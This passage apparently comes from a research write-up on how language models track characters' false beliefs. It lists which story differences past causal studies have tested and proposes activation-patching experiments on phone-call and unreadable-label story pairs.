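The causal studies cover only a small part of the changes that researchers have used to test models' answers.

| Difference between the two texts | Causal study |
|---|---|
| Whether one character can observe another | Prakash and colleagues |
| Which of two actions a character sees | *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* |
| What a stated belief says | *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* |
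| Whose belief the question is about | You and colleagues |
| Who hears about a move | none of these |
| Whether a character can read a label | none of these |
| Who wrote a misleading label | none of these |
| Whether a container is transparent | none of these |

The stories by You and colleagues include people telling each other things, sometimes deceptively. But the pairs used for swaps differ only in the question, so they do not isolate the effect of being told something.

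The phone-call pair would be a good place to start, with the story in which Mark phones John as the donor and the one in which he phones Anna as the recipient. A researcher could first find the subspace that controls the answer when John sees or misses the move, then swap that subspace between the phone-call stories. If the answer changes from "basket" to "box", information from sight and testimony probably affects the answer through a shared representation. Swapping only at the container word would not be enough, because the value slot there also holds real locations, so the researcher should also swap at the sentence about the call, where the text first identifies who was told.

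Researchers could run the same test for an unreadable label using the pair with the note on the box, copying activations from the story in which John can read into the one in which he can't. If copying activations at the sentence about reading changed the answer to "box", the model would be using John's ability to read to decide whether the note affects his belief.
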